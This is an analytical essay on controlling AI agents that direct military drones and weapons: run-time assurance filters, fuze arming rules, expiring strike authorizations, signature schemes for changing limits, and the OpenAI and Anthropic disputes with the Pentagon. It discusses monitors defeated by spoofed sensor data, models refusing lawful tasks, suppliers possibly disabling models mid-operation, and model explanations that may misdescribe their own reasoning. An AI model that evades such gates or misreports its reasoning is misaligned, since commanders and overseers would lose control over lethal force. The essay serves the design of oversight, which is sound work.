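Refusing a command isn't always enough to keep a moving aircraft within its limits. If an agent stops sending commands while a drone is flying toward the fence, the drone will keep going. Aircraft engineers deal with this through run-time assurance, which Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe as a filter on a controller that nobody has verified. It works in three steps:

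1. The untrusted controller, which may be a person, a neural network or an agent, proposes a command.
2. A simple monitor predicts whether the vehicle could still stay within its limits after carrying out that command.
3. If it could not, a verified backup controller takes over with a maneuver that engineers have checked in advance.

The prediction matters because a vehicle can be inside its limits and already certain to break them. The drone in the geofence example needs 40 m to brake from 20 m/s, so if it is flying straight at the fence from 30 m away, it will cross whatever anyone does next. A vehicle that can brake at rate a is safe while v² ≤ 2ad, where v is its speed toward the fence and d is the distance left. The monitor has to act while that condition still holds.

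Fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in midair, so their backup maneuver is usually a turn. The radius of a level turn is v²/(g tan φ), where v is the speed, g is gravitational acceleration and φ is the bank angle. A jet-powered combat drone flying at 200 m/s and banked at 60 degrees turns with a radius of 2.35 km. Its full circle is 4.7 km across, which barely fits in an operating area 6 km wide.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that the untrusted controller can become more complex without making the monitor harder to verify, and that engineers don't need to repeat the verification when the controller changes. This is a large advantage when the controller is a language model, whose behavior can shift with every update. The backup can also be much less capable than the agent, because it only has to turn the drone around, not find a target.

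### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The best evidence that an onboard check works comes from the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which protects F-16 pilots from crashing into the ground. Without needing a radio link, it compares the aircraft's predicted recovery path with a stored terrain map. If the path would meet the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

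In May 2016, a student pilot flying over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The jet fell from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. That count is undated, so the current total may be higher. The laboratory says that crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground account for 75% of F-16 deaths, and that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. According to Air Combat Command, testing that ended in 2010 included 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If those were a fair sample, the failure rate would be below 0.2%, at 95% confidence.

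Its designers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. They had asked pilots to dive at the ground and pull up at the last moment they found comfortable. They used the results to set a rule that the system should step in only when less than 1.5 seconds remained. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

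Published evidence on combat drones themselves seems much thinner. The closest recent flight test is by Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, who used the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that an AI pilot can also fly. Their software, Guardrails, blends the pilot's command with the backup's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup

Far from a limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. At the limit, λ is 1. For example, if the pilot commands a roll toward the fence at 40 degrees per second and the backup commands a roll away from it at 10 degrees per second, then at λ = 0.9 the jet rolls away at 5 degrees per second.

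Over five flights in September 2024, a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, area and g-force. The jet stayed inside the geofence and between the altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet. But it exceeded the g-limits by fractions of a g, because its controls responded in a more complicated way than the software's simple model predicted. It also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits as control passed back and forth.

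The team completed all 14 test points, but 14 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 19%. No AI flew the jet in these tests. A determined human is a reasonable substitute because the filter treats every command the same way, but an AI agent could try combinations of commands that a pilot would not.

An agent also tends to give higher-level orders than a pilot. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) checks whether a vehicle following an order, such as a route, could still reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget. A drone needs the same check because a route can be legal at every point and still leave too little battery to get home.

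All these guarantees depend on what the monitor measures. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which concerns radio networks, notes that the guarantees it found assume the monitor makes either no errors or random ones. An enemy who feeds the drone a false position can cause an error just when the check is needed.

The method doesn't fit weapon release as well as it fits flight, because the backup before release is simply to hold fire and there is usually no backup afterward.

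### Fuzes and physical signs of launch

The last check is inside the munition. The fuze, which sets off the main charge, also has to keep it from going off in a truck, in a soldier's hands or under a drone's wing. Redington (2024) recounts in an Army briefing, *Proving Fuze Safety*, that First World War fuzes mostly relied on one safety mechanism and were prone to going off by accident. In the Second World War, designers began to require two independent physical conditions before a fuze could arm.

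The American standard for fuze safety is MIL-STD-1316. The version in force is Revision F, published in August 2017 and listed as validated in February 2023 by Standards.ie's *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F Notice 1* (2023). Work on Revision G has started, according to *Joint Standardization Board Fuze / Initiation Systems* (Ostar-Exel and Picinic, 2026). *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (Janow, 2012) set out Revision F's main rules while it was being prepared. A fuze needs at least two independent safety features, and it may arm only after sensing conditions that occur during or after launch, such as an artillery shell's violent acceleration and subsequent spin.

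Under Army guidelines published by NDIA, a defense industry association, two features are independent only if the failure or subversion of one does not affect the other and the two sense different conditions. Velocity and acceleration don't count as different conditions.

According to Redington, the chance that a fuze arms before launch must be no more than one in a million. Two independent safety features that each fail once in 1,000 cases meet that limit exactly, because 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000. If a single fault also disables both features once in 10,000 cases, the chance of early arming is about a hundred times the limit.

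Redington also describes how to handle software that is too complicated to analyze: assign it a 100% chance of failure and check whether the remaining safeguards still meet the requirement. If a software trigger always fires at the wrong time, but the safeguards behind it fail only once in a million cases, the overall chance of failure is still one in a million. A designer can treat an agent the same way, by assuming it will request a forbidden release and asking what stops it.

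Drones make the physical signs harder to find. A munition dropped by a hovering quadcopter experiences only free fall and a rush of air, without the acceleration and spin of a gun launch. Some drones also have to return with their explosives, so the fuze may need to accept remote commands. Ostar-Exel and Picinic list new guidance for such fuzes (JOTP-057) and a 2025 order that gives weapons boards 30 days to respond to requests to arm small drones.

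Janow's rules imply that an agent should have no part in arming a munition. They require the safety features' controls to be isolated from everything else in the munition. Any software that isn't isolated from them has to meet the fuze standard itself, and no language model could come close to that.

A fuze check is dependable because it is narrow. It can establish that a munition has left the drone, but not whether the target is permitted, so a bomb released over a school still arms.

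### How MIL-STD-882 grades software

MIL-STD-882, the American standard for system safety, covers hazards of every kind. Revision E is in force with Change 1, which AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* dates to September 27, 2023. According to the standard, engineers can rarely estimate how often a piece of software will fail, so they grade it by how much control it has over a hazard and how bad the result could be.

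The original 2012 text of *MIL-STD-882E* has five grades of control. The last column gives the analysis that the standard requires, in addition to safety testing, when a failure could kill someone. The examples apply the grades to the drone mission.

| Grade | Control over the hazard | Possible example | Required analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, autonomous | Nothing else can step in | An agent's request fires the weapon directly | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
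| 2, semi-autonomous | An independent mechanism has time to step in | An agent steers a drone that has run-time assurance | The same as grade 1 |
| 3, redundant fault tolerant | Something else must complete the command, and there are independent safeguards | An agent's request needs a gate and the commander | Requirements, architecture and design |
| 4, influential | It informs decisions, but nobody has to act on it to prevent an accident | An agent reports the weather | Requirements and architecture |
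| 5, no safety impact | None | An agent drafts the leave roster | None, and no safety testing |

An outside gate can move the agent from grade 1 to grade 3, which removes the requirement to analyze its code. This matters greatly for a language model, because reading billions of numerical weights isn't code analysis in any useful sense. The gate then needs the strict analysis instead, and it is small enough for that to be feasible. An agent that only suggests targets doesn't automatically get a low grade, because the standard also covers information that people use for critical decisions.

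The standard also ranks remedies. Removing the hazard comes first, followed by changing the design, adding devices that interrupt an accident, giving warnings, and using signs, procedures and training. It advises against relying on the last group alone where a failure could kill. A system prompt is probably closest to a written procedure, so the same advice should apply to it.

### What the drone should do when it loses contact

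A drone that loses contact has four options. It can hover or circle, which gives the link time to recover but drains the battery, possibly while the drone is still being jammed. It can return to the launch point, which often restores contact on the way, but it needs a usable position and may lead an enemy to the crew. It can abort the mission by coming down in a place chosen beforehand, which is safer for other aircraft but may let the enemy capture a drone with live munitions. Finally, it can continue the attack.

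When a drone loses contact with its operator, flight and weapons need separate rules. For most missions, a sensible default is to lock the weapons, hold position for a minute or two and then return. To continue an attack, the drone must carry an authorization that expires, since nobody can withdraw it by radio.

Suppose that at 14:20 the commander approves an attack by drone 2 on target 4, limited to one munition. The drone is 8.4 km away and flies at 20 m/s, so it will arrive at 14:27. Under the mission's existing rule, the approval lasts ten minutes. Under a stricter rule, it would lapse 60 seconds after the last contact with headquarters.

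| Time | What happens | Fixed ten minutes | Lapse after 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:20 | The commander approves the attack | Valid | Valid |
| 14:24 | Jamming cuts the link | Valid | Valid until 14:25 |
| 14:26 | A bus stops beside target 4, and the commander's cancellation doesn't get through | Still valid | Expired |
| 14:27 | The drone reaches its release point | The gate allows release | The gate refuses, and the drone flies home |

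Under the ten-minute rule, the people on the bus depend on the drone's own sensors and any monitor it carries.

The fixed approval leaves up to ten minutes in which the commander may be unable to revoke it. The shorter rule reduces that to one minute, but it makes the target easier to defend by jamming. At 20 m/s the drone covers 1.2 km in 60 seconds, so a jammer that reaches a little over 1.2 km around the target would stop every strike. Under the fixed ten-minute approval, the jammer would have to reach 12 km. Against a drone flying at 100 m/s, it would have to reach 6 km even under the 60-second rule.

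The right duration depends on how quickly the scene can change. In a town, a minute is already long, and it is better to lose some lawful strikes to jamming than to allow more time. An hour could be reasonable for a radar on an uninhabited island.

The drone can easily enforce the expiry without satellite time, because an ordinary quartz clock that drifts by 20 parts per million is off by only 12 milliseconds after ten minutes. The drone's position is harder to determine, because an enemy who jams the radio will often jam satellite navigation too.

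### When the gate blocks a shot that should have gone through

Officers have good reason to dislike outside checks, because each one takes time and adds a part that can break. Wrongly blocking a defensive shot can kill people, just as wrongly permitting a strike can. Run-time assurance also assumes that a safe backup exists. A drone can turn away from a geofence, but a ship cannot safely do nothing when a missile is coming at it.

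The usual reply is that people can authorize bounds in advance and an onboard computer can check them in milliseconds. As far as speed goes, this is right. A missile flying at 300 m/s that the ship detects 24 km away arrives in 80 seconds. It would move less than 4 cm during checks that take 0.12 milliseconds, the median for the DroneServer software. It would travel almost a kilometer if a language-model monitor took 3.2 seconds to check, and 6 km if a human took 20 seconds.

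The reply is weaker on availability. Suppose a gate needs a clock, a position, a radar track, a valid order and a munitions count, and each is available 99.9% of the time. If they fail independently, all five are available together about 99.5% of the time, so the gate blocks about one legitimate shot in 200 because an input is missing.

Engineers can reduce such failures with three gates and a majority vote. If each gate wrongly refuses 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least two will do so together only 0.03% of the time. The same calculation applies to wrongly permitting a shot. But three identical copies contain the same bugs, so their failures are not independent. *GURU* (2026), which applies run-time assurance to teams of learned agents, reports, citing experience in nuclear power, that shared faults are the dominant concern in digital controls and that the established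 defense is to build the copies differently.

Setting the bounds is the hardest part. A fast processor can apply a rule in a fraction of a millisecond, but it can't correct a mistake someone made when writing the rule hours earlier. A captain might authorize automatic fire for 30 minutes at anything within 15 km that approaches faster than 250 m/s at an altitude below 500 m. The altitude limit protects airliners at cruising height, but it also prevents the ship from firing at a missile diving from an altitude of 10 km until the missile has almost reached the ship. If the captain removes the limit, the gate could permit the ship to shoot down an airliner, as the *Vincennes* did.

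Pilots can turn off Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, and an officer might ask for the same switch on a weapon gate. But a pilot who turns off ground avoidance mostly endangers himself or herself, while an officer who turns off a no-strike check endangers people who have no say in it. A ship's crew under attack is closer to the pilot's position because the crew's own lives are at risk. There is a fair case for a physical override that works only for shots at incoming missiles and aircraft, with each use recorded, but no fair case for an override for strikes on the ground.

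Before relying on defensive bounds, a force should run recorded radar tracks and simulated attacks through them and count the legitimate shots they block.

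## Who sets the limits, and who can change them?

A captain who sets a ship's defensive bounds before an attack can usually widen them during one. The gate keeps the ship's software within the bounds, but it doesn't stop anyone with the authority, or just the password, from changing them.

Besides the agent, four parties can have a say in a limit. The operator runs the equipment, the commander gives the orders, the supplier provides the model or the weapon, and the government makes the policies and laws that bind the others. In the hypothetical drone mission, a careful force might divide control among them as follows.

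| Part of the system | Who can change it | Who can't |
|---|---|---|
| Targets, area, time window and munitions limit | The commander, by signing a new order | The agent, the operator and the supplier |
| No-strike list | The staff that compiles it, at a higher headquarters | The mission's commander |
| How long an approval lasts | Higher headquarters | The mission's commander |
| The monitor's threshold | The force's testers | The agent, the operator and the commander |
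| The gate's code | Its engineers, who test every change | Everyone on the mission |
| The model | The supplier, with the force's consent | Everyone on the mission |

A commander who can sign a new order in a minute can relax any limit the order sets, and probably wants the strikes more than anyone else does. The commander can still control the time window, which mostly serves the commander's own plan, but another headquarters should control the no-strike list because it protects other people.

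In 2026, though, most of the public argument has been about whether a company that sells a model to the armed forces may limit how they use it, and whether it could enforce such a limit.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

In late February 2026, OpenAI agreed with the Department of War to deploy its models in classified environments. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines for the use of the company's technology: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social-credit scores.

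OpenAI relies on four things to hold the department to these limits. The models run only in the cloud, never on drones or other "edge" devices. OpenAI runs the "safety stack", the protective software around the model, and can update its classifiers at its own discretion. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances are "in the loop". The contract also restricts what the department may do.

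Under the arrangement, OpenAI controls part of the system. It can change a classifier's threshold, and the department can't demand a model without safety training. Operators and commanders can't change the threshold or the safety training. But the department writes some of the policies the contract refers to, which matters a great deal for weapons.

OpenAI's red line covers any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but its contract with the Defense Department is narrower. The contract allows "all lawful purposes" and bars the department from letting the system "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where a law, a regulation or the department's own policy already requires human control. The main policy is DoD Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but not human approval of each strike. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers behind the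 automation-bias experiments, ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive when the department revised it in 2023. He told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

OpenAI answers that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so a later change would not loosen it. The wording supports this most clearly in the sentence on testing, which cites the directive by its date, January 25, 2023. The sentence on directing weapons has no date, so a government lawyer could argue that it follows whatever policy is current. The additions to the agreement that OpenAI announced on March 2 concerned surveillance and intelligence agencies, not weapons.

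OpenAI could terminate the contract if the department broke the terms, but only after the violation and only if the company found out about it.

### Does cloud-only deployment rule out autonomous weapons?

OpenAI also argues that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons because that would require running a model on the weapon itself. This is true of some weapons. A drone can't reach a model in a data center while an enemy is jamming its link, and a model that takes seconds to answer can't guide the last moments of an attack on a moving truck.

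A model can choose a drone's target without running on the drone. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, points out that today's drones depend on a continuous link to a human operator, who flies them, identifies targets and fires. If a model in the cloud replaces the operator, the drone receives the same kind of command. The language models in the DroneServer tests directed aircraft through tool calls to a server, a method that doesn't depend on where the model runs.

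The link doesn't have to last throughout the attack. Suppose a drone is circling 2 km from a group of vehicles. A model in the cloud compares the images, picks one vehicle and sends its position with a release request. That might take ten seconds. Simple guidance software on the drone can do the rest, even if jamming starts right afterwards.

The directive's definition doesn't support OpenAI's argument either, because it depends on whether a system can select and engage targets by itself, not on where its computers are. CSIS therefore argues that the software that selects targets and directs weapons should count as an autonomous weapon in its own right.

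Cloud deployment lets OpenAI check every request and refuse service, but the company may not learn how an answer is used. Suppose the department's software sends six photographs and asks which one shows a launcher. A human analyst might send the same request. The department decides, on its side of the connection, whether a person reads the reply or a program passes it straight to a drone. A classifier could miss this difference even if it judged every request correctly, and real classifiers also misjudge some requests.

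The cleared staff might close the gap if they could trace where the model's answers go. OpenAI doesn't specify how many cleared staff it has, what they can access, or whether they can stop a request, so its statement that autonomous weapons use "cannot happen" seems too strong. Cloud-only deployment makes some autonomous weapons impractical and gives the company a chance to notice others.

### The Anthropic dispute

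Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the department to adopt new terms for AI vendors. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Two of OpenAI's three red lines are similar. After the talks failed, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it in Pentagon work.

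Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal designations. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found one to be "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had sufficient grounds to conclude that continuing to integrate Claude presented a national-security risk covered by the law. Anthropic disagreed and was weighing its options, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The rulings concern the government's power to exclude a supplier, so they don't settle whether Anthropic's limits were reasonable.

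The two sides also disagreed about what a supplier can do to a model after delivery. In March, government lawyers argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior during an operation if the company believed the military was crossing its red lines. Wired reported that an Anthropic executive denied this in a court filing. The executive wrote that once Claude was running on the military's systems, the company couldn't switch it off, change it or see what users entered, and that any update needed the consent of the government and the cloud provider.

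If that is accurate, Anthropic could not veto an operation, but it also could not detect a violation of its red lines. On classified networks, the limits depended on the contract, the military's good faith and whatever Claude had learned in training to refuse. OpenAI's arrangement gives the supplier more power to enforce its limits, which also gives it more power to interrupt the military's work.

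The government still has a fair point about training. A model may refuse a lawful task without anyone at the company intervening, and no test can find every such refusal in advance. An outside gate can't prevent these refusals because it can only block actions. The practical protection is to have a second supplier ready.

### The case against a private veto

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, requires agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, but they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The memorandum also calls for models from several vendors, to reduce dependence on any one.

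A democratic argument for this is that voters can remove a president, and a president can dismiss a general, but neither can dismiss the head of a private company. A practical argument is that a crew that plans around a tool needs to know it will still work in combat. CSIS goes further and argues that the government should own the software that directs unmanned weapons, just as it would not leave the nuclear arsenal with a private company. Private firms would still build the software.

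The case against letting a company switch off a model in the middle of an operation is strong. The company would see only a small part of the battle, and its staff would have no legal responsibility for the soldiers it left without support. The case against limits that both sides agree on before delivery is much weaker. A supplier that refuses to sell a model for a particular purpose hasn't vetoed an operation, because the government can buy from another supplier or build its own model.

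Allowing "all lawful purposes" also leaves much to the buyer's discretion. The department's own lawyers advise on what the law permits, and the department writes much of the policy that goes beyond the law. A supplier's limit is one of the few that the department can't rewrite by itself. This is a reason to have some limits outside the department's sole control, but not necessarily to leave them to companies, which can drop them when a contract is at stake.

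It is unclear how OpenAI's agreement fits with the memorandum. If OpenAI tightened a classifier and it began blocking legitimate requests, the department could reasonably call that degrading the system. Yet OpenAI presents its discretion to make such changes as its main safeguard.

### HIMARS and Starlink

Suppliers put limits on military equipment long before the dispute over language models, and some of those limits give suppliers much less power during a war than other limits do.

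In December 2022, The Wall Street Journal reported that the United States had secretly modified the HIMARS rocket launchers it gave Ukraine so that they couldn't fire long-range missiles such as the ATACMS. The rockets Ukraine had received for the launchers could fly about 80 km, while some versions of ATACMS can fly 300 km. In this case the supplier that set the limit was a government, and neither Ukrainian crews nor their commanders were supposed to be able to remove it. Ukraine fired its first ATACMS in October 2023, after Washington had agreed to supply them, so presumably someone had removed the block or provided launchers without it.

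The modification restricted which munitions a launcher could fire, but not where they could land. A launcher 30 km from the border could still hit Russian territory with a permitted rocket, and Washington relied on Ukrainian assurances to prevent that. So nobody had to modify a launcher when President Biden allowed some strikes across the border near Kharkiv in May 2024.

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, gives its supplier far more ongoing control. Ukrainian troops use it to communicate and to steer drones, and SpaceX can change where it works at any time. In September 2022, Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to activate it near Sevastopol for an attack on the Russian fleet. A Reuters investigation in 2025 found that Musk had also ordered coverage cut during a Ukrainian counteroffensive that month, including in part of the Kherson region. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

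Remote control also has good uses. In early 2026, after Russian forces put Starlink terminals on attack drones, SpaceX began cutting off terminals over Ukraine that moved too fast. Ukrainian media reported a limit of about 75 km/h. A speed check can't distinguish a Russian drone from a Ukrainian one, so Ukraine and SpaceX also introduced registration. Ukrainian authorities decide which terminals go on an allowlist, and SpaceX refuses service to the rest. This disables captured or smuggled terminals, but also the terminals of any Ukrainian unit that forgets to register them.

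A limit fixed before delivery, as on HIMARS, lets the buyer test the equipment and plan around what it can't do. It also keeps working under jamming. But the supplier can't change it if the enemy captures the launcher or the policy changes. A limit that the supplier can adjust remotely, as on Starlink, solves that problem but creates the dependence that NSPM-11 is meant to prevent. OpenAI's cloud service is much closer to Starlink than to HIMARS.

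Fixed limits seem better for strikes. The supplier and the government would agree on the limit in advance, and neither could change it during a mission. The Starlink registration scheme shares control differently, with the user's government deciding who is on the list and the company enforcing it.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US government's own limits on autonomous weapons are mostly in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, published as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define that phrase.

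Its requirements on time and area are more concrete. A system must complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must terminate the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. In the drone mission, a drone still on its way to target 4 at 16:00 would have to break off or get the operator's input. If jamming has cut the link, it has to break off.

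The directive sets no maximum time or area. It requires a result but doesn't specify the mechanism, so a designer could in theory try to satisfy it with a sentence in a system prompt. That would be hard to defend to testers, because the directive also requires rigorous verification, protection against tampering and system safety under MIL-STD-882E. Under its definition of failure, minimizing risk does not mean "never engaging targets".

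Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Some systems are exempt, including supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or drones against incoming missiles and other equipment. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

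Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt from the senior review. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. The drone mission, with twelve named targets, would probably qualify. If the commander replaced those names with "any air-defense radar", the system would need the review, because the weapon would be selecting the target and, under the directive, a general class of targets is not a specific group. Field commanders may not use a weapon outside its approved category, and a gate can enforce this by accepting only orders that list individual targets.

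A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. It is unclear whether a new version of a language model differs substantially, and suppliers release new versions every few months. The directive does require testing after software changes to confirm that critical safety features still work. This testing is easier when those features are in a separate gate.

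The directive also doesn't cover cyberspace capabilities, so an agent that attacks computer networks falls outside it. An agent that only proposes targets may fall outside it too, unless the department counts the agent as part of a weapon system. CSIS wants the definition to cover any software that can select and engage targets by itself. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favors tightening the existing terms, which people often confuse. CSIS's approach is better for agents that can reach a weapon, because a tool call can cause the same strike whichever computer it comes from.

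The directive's text may not last, because NSPM-11 ordered an update within 90 days, by September 3, and yearly reviews after that. In a June 12 letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned of the risks of a rapid revision and asked what the department would do if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. There seem to be no public reports of a new version, so the 2023 text is apparently still in force, although the department could have replaced it without publicizing the change. A gate built to enforce the directive would not stop the department from changing the rule, but it would hold an agent and its operator to the old rule until somebody changed the gate's settings.

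### The GAO report and the defense bill

A policy also needs people to apply it. The directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on October 14, 2026, that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were still incomplete in April. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office in charge had filled only three of its ten authorized positions for this work as of February. Its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which officials attributed to other priorities. The GAO recommended that the department address the staffing shortage and give the council a formal charter.

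The audit also found that officials think some of the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects don't always follow the guidelines closely, as Eisner (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. An unfinished effort in a plan doesn't mean that a weapon broke an engagement limit, and the audit's figures don't measure how often weapons do. They do show that the department has had few people available to check whether its programs follow its own rules, so it makes sense to put as many limits as possible into software that doesn't need daily inspection.

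Congress may turn some of the policy into law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the defense bill for fiscal 2027 with new rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the systems would have to:

- let human operators supervise them and intervene or terminate their actions
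- include fail-safe mechanisms for manual control
- give controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection

The bill would also write the existing review process into law and create a repository for failures and near misses. It would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for nuclear targeting. The bill does not reflect general opposition to AI weapons, since the committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

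Manual control and termination must work even when the agent doesn't cooperate, so in practice they require machinery outside the model. The record-keeping rule is harder to meet. A gate can easily log every request, the rule it applied and the result. But a language model's explanation of its choice may not describe what produced the choice, so a record of its "logic" could be misleading.

A statute would be harder to change than the directive because the Pentagon couldn't rewrite it alone. Testing could still be the weak point, because the bill relies on the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds. The House committee's version tells the Pentagon to update its own policy with many of the same issues in mind and leaves more of the details to it. The Arms Control Association called the Senate rules' path to final passage uncertain.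 Business groups were still lobbying both committees on October 6, the date of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). According to The Washington Sun, lawmakers were still weighing chip export controls for the bill on December 3, so its contents were not yet final.

### Controlling changes to the rules

Laws and directives don't determine who may edit a target list on the day of a mission. Suppose a launcher appears at 15:10 and the commander wants to add it as a thirteenth target. If one signature is enough, the change takes a minute, but there is no safeguard against the commander acting in haste. If a second officer at another headquarters must also sign, the launcher may leave before the change is approved, but someone with less at stake in the strike will have checked the evidence.

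A gate can check for both signatures when the system loads the new list. Anyone responsible for the mission could tighten a limit at once by removing a target, shrinking the area or withdrawing an approval, but loosening one would take two people. For the time window, a force might allow an urgent extension on one signature that lapses after ten minutes unless a second officer confirms it. It shouldn't allow temporary changes like this to the no-strike list, because a strike made before the change lapsed couldn't be undone.

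This arrangement doesn't suit a supplier, because tightening isn't always safe. A stricter setting may prevent a bad strike, but it may also cut off a crew that is defending itself, and a company far from the battle may not know which. The supplier and the force could instead both sign each version of the model and its classifiers, and the server would load only versions with both signatures. That would meet the memorandum's requirement for government knowledge and approval, and the supplier would keep some control over the limits it negotiated. Repairs would be slower, because a supplier that discovers a dangerous flaw on a Saturday night would have to find an official to approve the fix. The force should therefore at least be able to suspend the model by itself.

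A second signature also becomes a formality if headquarters receives forty requests a night. The gate can help commanders notice this by checking every action against both the original and current limits and recording when the results differ. If half of a month's strikes passed only because somebody had loosened a rule, the original limit no longer applies in practice, and a senior officer or an inspector should ask why.

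If a force's commander, headquarters and lawyers all want to remove a limit, no arrangement of signing keys will stop them, because they can sign the change together. The gate will then enforce the new rule as exactly as it did the old one.
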